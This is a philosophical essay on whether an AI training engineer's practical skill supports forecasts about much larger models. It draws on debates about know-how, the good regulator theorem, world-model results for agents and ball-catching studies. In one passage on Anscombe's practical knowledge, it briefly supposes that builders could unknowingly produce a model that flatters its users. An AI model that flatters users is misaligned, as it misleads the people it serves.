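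Barker argues that this case does not help Stanley and Williamson, because people say Pat knows how to do the stunts on the grounds that he knows how *one* could perform them, or how his pupils could. Stanley and Williamson's analysis requires him to know, of some way, that it is a way for *him* to perform them. If only his skis are broken, there may be such a way, but he still has the ability. If he has severe arthritis, he lacks the ability, but there also no longer seems to be a way for him to perform the stunts, and so there is none for him to know. The survey does not distinguish between these two readings of "knows how to", since a respondent with either in mind could give the same answer.

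Boylan's *Knowing How Is Knowing How You Are (or Could Have Been) Able* discusses a case more favourable to Stanley and Williamson. Rachmaninov breaks a finger and permanently loses the agility to play parts of his Third Piano Concerto, but he remembers perfectly how he used to play it. Stanley and Williamson say that he has lost the ability but kept the know-how. Unlike Pat, he once had his own way of doing it. As Boylan's title suggests, one can accept this and still tie know-how to ability by counting what a person could have been able to do. Barker concludes more broadly that both sides should accept that know-how entails ability and argue instead about whether ability is enough for know-how.

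AI laboratories have people like Pat. A research director who has not run a training job for years may know very well how one trains a large model, and may teach others to do it. His inability to do the work himself now is no reason to dismiss what he knows. But he can state much of it, so other people can learn it without acquiring the engineer's skill.

### A belief that is true by luck

Most philosophers deny that someone knows a fact if she believes it for good reasons but is right only by luck. Edmund Gettier made such cases famous. For example, someone who reads the right time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago has a true and reasonable belief about the time, but doesn't know what time it is. Know-how may differ from ordinary knowledge of facts in this respect.

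Cath turns this into an argument against intellectualism. In the example, Charlie wants to change a light bulb but has never seen the end of a bulb or the inside of a fitting. He reads correct instructions in *The Idiot's Guide to Everyday Jobs*, understands them perfectly and believes them. The book's disgruntled author had filled it with false instructions, but a computer error at the printer's replaced the entry on light bulbs, only in the copy Charlie bought, with random text that happened to be accurate.

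Cath claims that Charlie now knows how to change a light bulb, but does not know that the way in the book is a way for him to change one, because his belief is true only by accident. If both claims are right, Charlie has the know-how without the knowledge that Stanley and Williamson identify with it. The editors of the volume containing Cath's chapter suggested that Charlie could confirm the instructions by picturing the bulb turning in its fitting, so Cath specifies that Charlie has never seen these parts. Charlie could work out that the method would succeed if bulbs had the shape the book describes, but he has no independent reason to think that they do.

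Stanley and Williamson considered a weaker worry, that luck destroys knowledge of facts but never know-how, and replied that it sometimes destroys know-how too. As Cath notes, this does not help against Charlie, because a single case of having one without the other refutes the claim that they are identical. An intellectualist must either say that Charlie knows the fact despite his luck, which means giving up a widely held principle about knowledge, or insist that he does not know how to change a bulb, even though he will succeed at the first attempt by following instructions he understands.

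Pavese reports an argument by John Gibbons that gives some support to the second answer. Gibbons argues that a person who defuses a bomb by happening to cut the right wire does not defuse it intentionally, probably because he did not know which wire to cut. If lucky success is not intentional, perhaps Charlie's is not either. But the man with the bomb is guessing, whereas Charlie has a definite plan with reasons behind it, and it would be odd to say that he changed the bulb unintentionally.

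In another of Cath's cases, the person doesn't even have the belief. Jodie learns to juggle on Saturday. On Sunday, a very reliable device for detecting false memories wrongly indicates that she imagined the lesson and remembers a method that would not work. She sensibly stops believing that she knows how to juggle and that the method works, but she still seems to know how to juggle. Pavese replies to a similar case from Kieran Setiya, in which a man recovering from an injury does not believe that he can clench his fist, but then clenches it. She suggests that if he acts intentionally, he must give success at least some probability, and that even this could count as a kind of knowledge. Jodie may have a little confidence left too, but that falls far short of knowing "this is a way for me to juggle", as the schema requires.

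A case like Charlie's could easily happen in a laboratory. An engineer might copy a setting from a report whose author had invented the numbers, and the setting might happen to suit her model. She could then train the model without trouble, and do it again next month. At least at first, her belief that the setting would work would be true by luck. If Cath is right, the engineer would already know how to train the model but would not yet know the fact that explains her success. A successful run with a copied setting is therefore weak evidence that the engineer knew why it would work.

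### Skill as a disposition to know

Stanley and Williamson returned to the subject in 2017 with *Skill*, which gives knowledge of facts a different role. Like Ryle, they treat skill as a disposition, but they take it to be a disposition to *know*. On their account, someone skilled at an activity is disposed to form the knowledge suitable for guiding each particular act, and a skilled act is one guided by such knowledge.

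The knowledge differs from one occasion to the next. A good conversationalist comes to know at one moment that she should speak now and at another that she should stop. No rule she could memorise beforehand would pick out all the right moments, and no one could apply such a rule fast enough. An archer needs to know how to shoot this arrow from this bow, in this wind, at that target. If she knew only a general formula, she would still have to work out what it required for this shot.

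The account answers an objection to intellectualism from Hubert Dreyfus, who compared rules to training wheels. Beginners need them, but experts respond directly to situations that no rule covers, so Dreyfus concluded that experts do not act on reasons at all. Stanley and Williamson accept that experts are flexible but reject his conclusion, because it would follow only if every reason had to be a general rule, and an expert can also act on a fact that she learned a second ago and will never use again.

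They also argue that skill is different from the power to do things. If two weightlifters use the same technique but one can press 100 pounds and the other 150, they differ in strength but are equally skilled. Each knows how to grip the bar and when to use full force. A person becomes more skilled by acquiring more or better relevant knowledge, or by acquiring it faster. Similarly, one engineer may be better than another because she spots trouble earlier, notices more signs of it, or can tell a bad batch of data from a learning rate that is too high. More computers would let her train larger models but would not make her more skilled.

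Reading may not be enough to produce this kind of knowledge. Stanley and Williamson imagine John, a neuroscientist who has been unable to move since birth and has learned every proposition in the books and papers of a perfected neuroscience. An operation lets him move, and being able to control his body lets him grasp new propositions, or grasp old ones in a new way. He can ride a bicycle only after that. If something similar holds for training models, the engineer may come to know things during a run that an outsider with all her documents could not, though they would be things like "that is too steep, now, for this model".

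Stanley and Williamson call their account intellectualist because they define the disposition by the knowledge it produces. They avoid a regress like Ryle's by denying that forming this knowledge is in general a further skill. Robert Stalnaker has argued that, on a plausible view of what knowledge of facts is, someone can hold that skilled action manifests such knowledge without being an intellectualist in Ryle's sense. The disagreement is partly about the label "intellectualist". Both sides now agree that skill is a disposition and that knowing a set of rules in advance is not enough for it.

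A skilled person may store her knowledge as general truths or form it case by case, and the difference matters a great deal to anyone who wants to learn from her. Suppose the engineer deals with a jump in the loss three times in one year. In March she sees that the learning rate is too high for this model at this stage, in June that the last batch of data is corrupt, and in October that the loss will settle if she leaves it alone. Each time she knows a true proposition and acts on it, just as the intellectualist claims. But none of the three is a general truth about AI models, and by the end of the year she may have forgotten them all and still be as skilled as ever.

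She may remember them and draw general conclusions. Stanley and Williamson allow that a skill can include lasting knowledge, such as a chess player's knowledge of openings, and an experienced engineer may have similar knowledge. But their account does not require it, so her skill could consist of knowing facts without including any general premise for a forecast. The journalist's interview also gives her little chance to use case-by-case knowledge, because she has no failing run in front of her and has to answer from what she has retained or can work out on the spot.

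## From "this is a way to do it" to a forecast about a later system

Suppose that Stanley and Williamson are right, and that the engineer's skill consists of knowing, of certain ways of doing things, that they are ways for her to do them. The builder's inference still has some distance to cover before it reaches the journalist's question. Written out in full, it assumes that:

1. her skill contains propositions;
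2. some of these propositions are general;
3. they are general enough to cover the later system;
4. they describe what that system will do, and not only how to produce it;
5. she can state them.

If all five hold, she can give the journalist true premises for a forecast, because anything a person knows is true. If any of them fails, she has to base her forecast on something besides her skill, such as experiments she has read about.

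To test the premises, suppose that over several years the loss has jumped in forty of the engineer's runs, on models of between 1 and 10 billion parameters. Each time she followed the same rule of going back to the last good copy and halving the learning rate. All forty runs recovered and finished with a loss below a target her team had set beforehand. Her company now plans a model with 1 trillion parameters, a hundred times as many as the largest of the forty.

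### Whether the skill contains propositions

The grammatical evidence for intellectualism is fairly strong, but it supports only a weak version of the view. Habgood-Coote, in *Knowledge-How, Abilities, and Questions*, takes the distinction between weak and strong intellectualism from Ephraim Glick. Weak intellectualism holds only that know-how has propositions as its object. Strong intellectualism adds that the skilled person knows those propositions in the way people know ordinary facts. The grammar doesn't support this addition, because there are other relations to a proposition besides knowing it, such as being able to remember it. Habgood-Coote proposes that knowing how to do something is being able to *answer* the question of how to do it, which is compatible with the grammar.

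If he is right, the engineer may keep none of her answers between runs, just as on Stanley and Williamson's later account of skill. We can't tell from her log, which would look the same whether she had known all along that halving the rate would work or had worked it out afresh each time. But the other four premises raise difficulties even if strong intellectualism is true.

### Whether any of them is general

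In *Success and Knowledge-How* (2003), the philosopher Katherine Hawley tied know-how to success in more than a single case. Her condition, in the version that Ludușan (2020), in *Knowledge-How, Ability, and Counterfactual Success*, discusses, is that someone knows how to do a thing only if she would succeed in doing it if she tried under normal conditions. With W(w, c) for "w works in circumstances c", and C for the set of normal circumstances, a person who knows how to do something by method w must satisfy

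∀c ∈ C: W(w, c)

One lucky rescue would not be enough. *From Yuri Cath*, a tribute to Hawley, notes that she deliberately kept her analysis neutral between intellectualism and anti-intellectualism, and that both sides came to draw on it.

Even good bakers sometimes spoil a loaf, so Hawley considered two ways to allow for failure. One is to narrow the task to exclude the failures, so that a baker knows how to make delicious bread when she has the ingredients, she is concentrating and the oven keeps working. The other is to require only that she would usually succeed. Ludușan prefers to allow occasional failure, because even experts fail, and suggests using statistics to decide when a series of successes is too unlikely to be luck. The model is Ronald Fisher's experiment with a colleague who claimed she could taste whether the tea or the milk had gone into the cup first. Fisher prepared eight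 cups, four of each kind, and she had to pick out the four of one kind. There are 70 ways to choose four cups out of eight, so someone guessing would get them all right with a probability of 1/70, or about 1.4%.

To apply the same test to the forty rescues, we need to know how often a run recovers without the rule. If nine runs in ten would have recovered anyway, the probability of forty recoveries in a row is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%, which is close to the tea-taster's figure. If the rate is 95%, the probability is about 13%, and the record is poor evidence that the rule does anything. The engineer does not know which rate is closer to the truth, because she never left a run alone after a jump.

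Even if the rule does work, a general pattern of success need not come from knowing anything general. Habgood-Coote compares two sentences. "Bilal knows how to spell 'DOG'" reports one thing that Bilal knows. "Elsa knows how to calm people down" is most naturally taken to mean that whenever someone needs calming, Elsa knows how to calm that person. The sentence generalises about Elsa, but each thing she knows may concern one person on one afternoon. (He warns that sentences of this sort are probably a rather limited class.) "The engineer knows how to rescue failing runs" might be like the sentence about Elsa. With K for "she knows that", it could mean either of these:

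∀c ∈ C ∃w: K W(w, c)

∃w: K (∀c ∈ C: W(w, c))

In the upper formula, for each run, she knows of some way that works in that run. In the lower one, she knows of a single way that it works in all of them. A forecast needs a premise like the lower one. Someone who had rescued forty runs with forty different remedies might satisfy only the upper formula. The engineer used one rule throughout, so it is reasonable to credit her with knowing the general proposition too, provided the rule was responsible for the successes.

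### From ten billion parameters to a trillion

Let C be the sizes from 1 to 10 billion parameters, and let C* contain only the planned size, 1 trillion. The fact that w works everywhere in C does not entail that it works in C*. For example, if w worked on every model below 100 billion parameters and on none above, it would work everywhere in C but fail in C*. The entailment would hold if C* were part of C, or if the engineer could add a premise such as "whatever works at one size works at every larger size". But that premise is a general claim about model sizes, and she did not learn it by rescuing small models.

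Within the range, her record supports a definite conclusion. If each rescue fails with the same probability p, independently of the others, the probability of forty successes is

(1 − p)⁴⁰

which falls below 5% once p is greater than about 7.2%. She can therefore put an upper limit of about 7.2% on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. Even this depends on assumptions. If thirty-eight of the forty models had fewer than 2 billion parameters, she has learned little about models with 9 billion. If all forty ran on the same machines and drew on the same data, they may have succeeded for a shared reason, and they should then count as fewer than forty independent trials.

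Now let q be the probability that the rule fails at 1 trillion parameters. The probability of her record is still (1 − p)⁴⁰. Because q does not appear in this expression, her record is equally probable whether the rule always fails at that size or never does. She can draw a conclusion about q only by assuming a connection between q and p, and that conclusion is no more reliable than the assumption. She may have good reasons to expect the rule to help with the large model, but 7.2% is not a limit on her chance of being wrong about it.

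A person can, however, know truths that go far beyond anything she has done. Bengson and Moffett describe Louis, a competent mathematician who knows a procedure for finding any digit of π, although no human being could carry it as far as the 10⁴⁶th. In *Knowing how*, Cath treats the case as a challenge to the idea that know-how requires ability. Ludușan replies that a task beyond all human powers is irrelevant to what Louis knows how to do. For forecasting, the important point is that Louis can trust the procedure at digits he will never reach because he can rely on a proof that covers every digit, not because he got the first hundred right. The engineer would be in a similar position if she had a well-supported theory of why halving the rate works and the theory applied to models of any size. Such a theory would be the best support for the premise that her knowledge covers the later system,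 but forty successes do not amount to one.

Philosophers of science have studied this problem in medicine and public policy. Reiss (2017) describes the usual picture, in which researchers first draw a conclusion about the system they tested and then use it to infer something about the system they care about. Nancy Cartwright has argued that "it works here" is a weak basis for "it will work there". A cause usually needs other conditions to produce its effect, and these may be missing in the new setting. The jumps in the forty small models may have come from a learning rate that was too high. If the jumps in the large model came mostly from faulty hardware, halving the rate would not prevent most of them.

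People don't always notice when they apply a method outside its range. In *Methods as a form of engineering knowledge*, Stacey, Eckert and colleagues give the example of Six Sigma, a set of techniques that arose in factory quality control. Manufacturers measured how far products deviated from the norm and reduced the variation until even an item six standard deviations away would work. Companies then applied the techniques to product development, including parts that are hard to measure, such as communication. One company measured the distances between desks to find out who might be talking to whom. It claimed to have gained useful insights, and perhaps it had, but the method's success in factories could not justify that claim.

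Daniel Steel's *Across the Boundaries* (2008) describes a problem he called the extrapolator's circle. A researcher who wants to apply a result from a test population to a target has to show that the two are alike in the ways that matter. But if she already knew the target well enough to show that, she would hardly need the test population. Likewise, the engineer could establish that a trillion-parameter model responds as small ones do by studying trillion-parameter models, but then she wouldn't need her forty runs. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* reviews Steel's book with language models in mind, and suggests that many difficulties in research on them are questions about the limits of extrapolation.

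Steel's solution is comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out the steps by which a cause produces its effect in the test population. They then examine the target only at the steps where the two are likely to differ, so limited knowledge of the target is enough. One of his examples is aflatoxin, a poison that certain moulds produce. He argued that rats are a better guide than mice to whether it causes cancer in people, because rats process it as humans do. Experimenters have also found that it causes cancer in infant mice, so the two species may differ less than he thought. *Models and mechanisms* also defends the method as a way to extrapolate despite relevant differences and limited information about the target. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* compares it with other strategies, including simply counting cases, and argues that an extrapolation becomes more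 reliable the more directly researchers establish that the mechanisms are similar.

The engineer could improve on a count of forty cases out of forty by finding out what happens inside a small model just before a jump and then looking for the same signs in the first days of the large run. This is practical for the next generation of models, but it requires a target that somebody can examine, at least in part. A toxicologist who wants to know about people can study human liver cells. With a new kind of system, there may be nothing to examine yet, and Steel's method can't begin until somebody has built at least part of it.

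### What to do and what will happen

Even if a rule held at every size, the engineer might not learn from it what she wants to know about the model. In *Technology as Applied Science* (1966), the philosopher Mario Bunge examined how technological rules relate to scientific laws, and what he called "the alleged validating power of action." A rule has the form "to get B, do A", while a law describes what happens, whether or not anyone wants it. Kornwachs puts Bunge's contrast in logical form in *A Formal Theory of Technology?*. He represents a law as a conditional, "if A, then B", which is true or false, whereas a rule is effective or ineffective.

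| Does someone do A? | Does B happen? | "If A, then B" | "To get B, do A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | True | Effective |
| Yes | No | False | Ineffective |
| No | Yes | True | Unknown |
| No | No | True | Unknown |

Physicists believe that their laws hold for black holes, although they cannot experiment on one. But we can't assume that an engineer's rule works where nobody has been able to follow it, so for the planned model, the rule belongs in the rows marked "unknown".

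Someone who knows a law can use it to support rules. Bunge's later essay *Ethics and Praxiology as Technologies* maintains that any law with a practical application gives two rules, one for attaining a goal and one for avoiding an unwanted effect. His example is a supposed law that crime rises in proportion to unemployment. A government that accepted this law would have reason to create jobs if it wanted less crime, and to avoid destroying jobs if it wanted to keep crime from rising. Kornwachs, following Bunge, denies that a rule can be strictly deduced from a law, and points out that a rule involves a goal, whereas a law does not.

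The reverse step is much weaker, because a rule can work even when its user is wrong about why. In Hawley's example, as Cath reports it, Susie annoys Joe whenever she tries to, and she believes that her smoking does it. In fact, the way she taps the cigarette packet annoys him. Her rule, "to annoy Joe, smoke", has worked every time, but it would fail if she took her cigarettes from a tin.

Hawley concluded that Susie does not know how to annoy Joe, which gives a defender of the builder's inference some support. If know-how rules out mistakes like Susie's, then people who know how to train models must have some correct idea of what makes their methods work. But that idea can be very limited. Susie could find out about the tapping and still not know whether Joe minds the sound or the fidgeting, so she could not predict whether a clicking pen would annoy him. The engineer is in a similar position,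 which Kornwachs calls "know how without know why". In each of the forty rescues she did two things at once, so her record fits a law about earlier copies, a law about learning rates, or one that requires both.

Some skills give people knowledge of what things will do. In *Skill*, Stanley and Williamson mention that an outfielder's skill at fielding lets him know where a fly ball will land. The engineer's rule also includes a prediction, that the loss will start falling again. But her team judged all forty runs by the loss. Suppose that twelve of the finished models could multiply three-digit numbers and twenty-eight could not. The record would still be forty successes out of forty, and nobody could learn from it which abilities the trillion-parameter model will have.

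The engineer might reply that she is not limited to what she has measured, because she and her colleagues decide what kind of model to make. Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) gives this reply some support. Anscombe held that someone who acts intentionally knows what she is doing without observing it, and called this practical knowledge. She imagined a man going round a shop with a list while a detective writes down everything he buys. If the basket doesn't match the detective's record, the record is wrong, but if it doesn't match the shopping list, the mistake is in what the man bought.

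When a model does not match its builder's plan, she changes the model, as a shopper changes what is in his basket to match his list. A forecast that does not match the model is wrong, like a detective's inaccurate record of what the shopper bought. A plan can still be good evidence of how a model will turn out if the builders can test for the property they want and will keep training until they get it. But it is not good evidence about anything they left out. Anscombe observed that a man sawing a plank may know that he is sawing it but not that the plank belongs to Smith. Similarly, people who set out to build a model that answers politely and does arithmetic correctly may not know that they are also building one that flatters its users.

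Makers may not know that they are achieving what they intend. Donald Davidson described a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies. He doubts that the last one is legible, but if it is, he has made it intentionally. Kirley, in *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success*, calls this the most famous counterexample to Anscombe's claim, and describes a recent defence on which the man's knowledge concerns an action still in progress. "I am making ten copies" can be true of someone who never finishes them. This defence may save Anscombe's claim, but it makes practical knowledge less useful to a forecaster, because "We are building a model that never deceives anyone" could be true of a project that never produces one.

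### Putting the knowledge into words

The engineer can state her rule in one sentence, but that sentence may not tell the journalist everything she knows. Her case may therefore not fit Edward Craig's suggestion, reported by Habgood-Coote, that knowing how to do something is being able to teach it to others. Suppose that a colleague follows her sentence to the letter after forty jumps of his own, on models of similar size, and only thirty-one of his runs recover. She may have been choosing how far to go back by the look of the curve, without noticing. Her forty recoveries out of forty came from what she did, so his thirty-one out of forty is the better guide to how well the rule works as she wrote it down.

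Such cases are to be expected on Habgood-Coote's account. He takes know-how to be the ability to find detailed answers in practical situations while acting, "on the fly". A climber who has learned to scale a difficult wall may be unable to work out how to do it without the holds in front of her. Similarly, the engineer may need a training run in front of her to find the answers, and nobody can yet show her a run of the trillion-parameter model.

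A forecast can have value even if the forecaster cannot state her reasons. Stanley and Williamson's wine-taster knows through his skill that a wine is a Bordeaux, though he might be unable to explain how he can tell. His friends can still trust him, because they can check the label afterwards and count how often he is right. The engineer may also have a well-founded feeling about the large model that she cannot put into words. To trust that feeling, the journalist would need a record of the engineer's earlier forecasts about models much larger than any she had trained, which her forty successful rescues do not provide.

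The dispute over intellectualism can settle at most whether the engineer's skill contains propositions. What those propositions are about, how far they extend and whether she can state them depend on what she has learned about training models. The journalist would know no more about the trillion-parameter model if philosophers agreed that know-how is knowledge of facts, and anyone could still calculate the 7.2% limit from the engineer's log if they agreed with Ryle that it isn't.

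## Whether successful control requires a predictive model

Control theory, which deals with systems such as thermostats and autopilots, offers an argument that anyone who reliably controls a system must in some sense have a model of it. If that model predicts how the system responds to each action, then skilled people have general knowledge of what their systems will do, which the engineer's forty rescues did not establish. This would hold whatever philosophers decide about know-how.

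### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, gave the argument its classic form. They wanted to show that the designer of an air traffic control system, for example, cannot do without a model, and that a brain must form models of its surroundings. In their set-up, events in a system (S) and the responses of a regulator (R) together determine an outcome (Z). When a hunter shoots at a pheasant, S covers the bird and the gun, R is what happens in the hunter's brain, and Z is a hit or a miss. Regulation is successful if the outcome varies as little as possible, which they measure by its entropy:

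H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

With logarithms to base 2, the entropy is 1 if hits and misses are equally likely, about 0.97 if 60% of the shots hit, and 0 if every shot has the same result. (By this measure a hunter who always missed would do as well as one who always hit.)

The theorem states that the simplest of the best regulators always responds to the same event in the same way. If a regulator sometimes responds to an event with one action and sometimes with another, and the two actions lead to different outcomes, it could use the action with the more common outcome more often. This would make the outcomes more uneven and lower their entropy, so the original regulator was not one of the best. In a best regulator, all the responses to a given event must therefore lead to the same outcome, so using only one of them is simpler and works equally well.

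Conant and Ashby's theorem is much weaker than their paper's title suggests. They accept that some of the best regulators are not models, and call these unnecessarily complex. They also count a regulator as a model as long as a fixed rule matches its actions to the system's events. A caretaker who turns the heating on whenever it is below 10 degrees outside follows such a rule, but nobody could use it to work out tomorrow's weather, or how hot the building would get if he left the heating on in July. johnswentworth (2023), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that such a regulator need not reconstruct the values of the system's variables, but adds that limiting the information available to it can force it to use a real model. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) similarly says that a thermostat contains a model in the theorem's sense, but that the theorem does not require this model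 to anticipate anything.

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version that holds for every good regulator. If a system can keep things within a set of good states indefinitely, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them consistently. At each moment, the observer credits it with believing that the surroundings are in one of the states from which it will keep succeeding. This works even for a doorstop, whose "belief" never changes because it has only one state. Virgo and colleagues conclude that the model belongs as much to the observer as to the system, and that it may be trivial. The engineer is surely more like a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue, than a doorstop, but we know that from watching her work, since the theorem would hold either way.

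### What an agent's choices reveal

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, also find the 1970 theorem too weak, because the fixed rule could prescribe the same action in every state. People use "world model" loosely, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that even a rule for choosing actions can count as containing one. Richens and colleagues' own result concerns a more useful kind of world model, a set of estimates of transition probabilities, written P(s′ | s, a). Each estimates the probability that the environment moves to state s′ if the agent takes action a in state s. Anyone who had them all could simulate the environment step by step.

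The result assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that an agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities of moving between states stay the same over time. The agent sees the current state and chooses its actions without randomness. It must be able to pursue many different goals, each of which is a sequence of up to n sub-goals or a choice between several such sequences, where n is the goal's depth. For every goal up to that depth, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent, where δ is the failure rate. The result does not depend on the agent's internal design or training.

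Suppose a robot of this kind can push a sticking door, which opens with probability 0.3 on each push, and an investigator wants to learn this probability from the robot's choices alone. She gives it a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can raise its left arm and then push the door 100 times with at most k openings, or raise its right arm and then push 100 times with more than k openings. Its first movement shows which it is attempting. The chance of at most 29 openings is about 46%, so when k is 29 a perfect robot raises its right arm. The chance of at most 30 is about 55%, so when k is 30 it raises its left. The investigator tries every k from 0 to 100, sees that the robot switches arms at 30, and estimates the probability as 30/100. An imperfect robot might switch at a somewhat lower or higher k.

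Each push adds two sub-goals, getting to the door to push it and then obtaining the required result. The first movement adds one more, so 100 pushes make a goal of depth 201. With P for the true probability, Richens and colleagues prove that

|estimate − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For the sticking door, the bound works out as follows.

| Pushes | Depth n | Largest error if δ = 0.1 | Largest error if δ = 0.9 |
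|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.48 | No useful limit |
| 10 | 21 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 201 | 0.048 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 2,001 | 0.015 | 0.046 |

With a hundred times as many pushes, the largest possible error is ten times smaller. An observer can infer the probability fairly accurately even from the behavior of a robot that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, if its goals are long enough. Rare events are an exception. If the door fell off its hinges once in a thousand pushes, the bound for 100 pushes and δ = 0.1 would be about 0.0033, over three times the probability itself. The robot could act as if the accident were impossible and still be as competent as the theorem requires.

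Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the assumption about δ, but the average error was still low and fell at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. This is encouraging, though the environment was far smaller than those engineers deal with.

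The theorem does not extend to agents that pursue only immediate goals. Suppose a robot has to light a lamp with its next action, and one button works with a probability of 0.9 and another with a probability of 0.2. The robot presses the first. It would do the same if the probabilities were 0.5 and 0.4, so its choice shows which button is better but not how good either is. Richens and colleagues prove that for such agents, even those that always choose perfectly, no method of questioning can put any useful limit on the transition probabilities.

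*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and do not see the whole state of the environment. The agent's goals must still concern the environment's real states. Cifuentes notes that if they concern only what the agent observes, it can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. The engineer's goal concerned only what she observed, since her team judged its runs by the loss.

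### Control by correction

Richens and colleagues contrast their result with the view of the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model. An agent that can keep looking at the world has less need to predict it. Conant and Ashby had already described this kind of control in cows. A centre in the cow's brain raises heat production, but only after her blood has cooled. Usually the nerves in her skin detect cold air first, and her body produces more heat before her blood cools. Conant and Ashby call correction after the event primitive and inferior because some variation always remains, though it can still be very effective.

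An operator has to keep the water in a tank close to a mark for 100 minutes. Each minute, random changes in the flow move the level up or down, with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and a leak lowers it by 0.2 cm. If she corrects the level, she reads the gauge every minute and adds or removes water before the next changes occur.

| What the operator does | Average distance below the mark at the end | Standard deviation at the end | Chance of ending within 3 cm of the mark |
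|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 cm | 10 cm | 3% |
| Adds 0.2 cm every minute for the leak, without looking at the gauge | 0 cm | 10 cm | 24% |
| Corrects half of each deviation, unaware of the leak | 0.4 cm | 1.15 cm | 99% |
| Corrects the whole of each deviation, unaware of the leak | 0.2 cm | 1 cm | 99.7% |

An operator who knows the exact size of the leak but never looks at the gauge does far worse than one who doesn't know about the leak but keeps correcting the water level. The second operator does need some knowledge of cause and effect, because turning the tap the wrong way would make each correction harmful. But she doesn't need to know much about how strong that effect is, since a tap that delivered only half the water she intended would only move her from the last row to the one above. She also needs a working gauge and enough time to act before the tank overflows or runs dry.

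The world-model theorem does not apply to her, because she pursues a single goal, one minute at a time, rather than a wide range of long ones. Her records may still contain knowledge she lacks. If she corrects fully and a colleague averages her 100 gauge readings, he will find the level was about 0.2 cm too low, give or take 0.1 cm, and may begin to suspect a leak.

### Correction in training

Trainers work much like the operator at the gauge, and restarts are a normal part of large runs. A finished run is therefore weaker evidence of their foresight than it would be if they had never intervened.

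A successful run is weaker evidence of foresight when the team can correct failures along the way. Suppose a run has ten stages, and one team's settings work with a probability of 95% at each stage, while a second team's work with a probability of 80%. If neither team can intervene, their probabilities of finishing are 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the first team is 5.6 times as likely to succeed. If both teams can detect a failed stage and retry it, with up to three attempts per stage and the same chance each time, the probabilities rise to 99.9% and 92%, and the first team is only 1.08 times as likely to succeed. An outsider who heard only that the run had finished would then learn almost nothing about which kind of team had trained the model. She could learn more from the log, because the first team's settings fail at the first attempt about once in every two runs,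 and the second team's about twice in every run.

Trainers cannot correct everything during a run. They usually choose the number of parameters before it begins, for example, and a series of good decisions of that kind would be better evidence of foresight than a series of good corrections. Correcting well also takes some prediction, since the engineer has to judge whether a jump in the loss will come back down if she leaves it alone. But she is predicting only a few hours ahead, about a run she can observe.

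Perhaps she is also good at planning long sequences of steps in her usual work. Even if training runs met all the assumptions of Richens and colleagues, which is doubtful, her skill would imply a predictive model only of the environment in which she is competent, the training of models with 1 to 10 billion parameters.

Richens and colleagues also argue that coping with a new environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the old one. Suppose overheated machines and faulty calculations tend to appear in the same hour. The engineer can plan around both if she knows how often they occur together and what usually follows, even if she doesn't know whether the heat causes the faults or the reverse. If her company moves to a building with better cooling, she does need to know which causes which, and her success in the old building doesn't show that she knows.

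The last of the five premises behind the builder's inference requires a model that she can state, but she might be unable to state a model that an investigator could extract from her choices. Richens and colleagues say that their theorem supports no deeper claims about what an agent knows. The robot at the door only raised one arm or the other, and the investigator worked out the probability of 0.3. Richens and colleagues' small test environment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities, so at 101 questions each, the investigator would need about 200,000 questions to recover them all this way.

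The journalist could still use this idea on a small scale. He could ask the engineer whether she would rather bet that at most seven of her next ten failing runs will recover, or that more than seven will, and then change the number until she switches sides. This might reveal an expectation she had never put into words.

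## What experiments show about skilled people's predictions

Psychologists have tested whether skilled people understand and can predict what they are good at. They measure what people can do separately from what the same people can describe or predict. Ball games suit these tests because a ball lands within a second or two, so an experimenter can check hundreds of answers in a day.

### Catching a ball

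Someone trying to catch a ball thrown straight at her has to judge whether to stay put, run forward or run back. In *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010) investigated whether people who can do this know how they do it.

The information they need is in the angle at which they look up at the ball. Suppose a ball leaves the thrower's hand at eye height, moves forward at speed u and will reach the catcher's eye after T seconds. If we ignore air resistance, its height above eye level after t seconds is ½gt(T − t), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and its horizontal distance from her is u(T − t). The tangent of her angle of gaze, α, is the height divided by the distance:

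tan α = ½gt(T − t) / [u(T − t)] = gt / 2u

The tangent therefore grows steadily until the ball arrives. If the thrower launches the ball at 45 degrees, the catcher looks up at about 27 degrees when the ball is at its highest and at 45 degrees just before it reaches her, so her gaze keeps rising while the ball falls. If the ball is going to land in front of her, her gaze drops before it lands, and if it is going over her head, her gaze rises faster and faster.

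Catchers run at whatever speed keeps the angle of their gaze to the ball rising at a slowing rate. Like the operator at the water tank, they keep correcting as they go, so they can reach the ball without knowing in advance where it will land. When a fly ball is coming straight at an outfielder, he may therefore know only which way to run now. That may be less than Stanley and Williamson assume, since they take his skill to let him know where the ball will come down.

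Reed and colleagues first asked 18 people who thought themselves better than average at ball games how they would know whether to move to catch a ball. Only one, a physics graduate student, mentioned the angle of gaze, but he was working out the answer on the spot and got it wrong. The others either credited "experience" or claimed to watch for the highest point of the flight, which a catcher facing the ball cannot see.

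In the next experiment, the researchers explained the angle of gaze to 24 students and asked how it would change during five kinds of throw. Accuracy ranged from 98% to 28%, with the lowest for a ball caught at eye level. Most students thought their gaze would go up and then down during that throw, and they were as confident about this answer as about the others. Those who played for their university or region did no better than those who hardly played.

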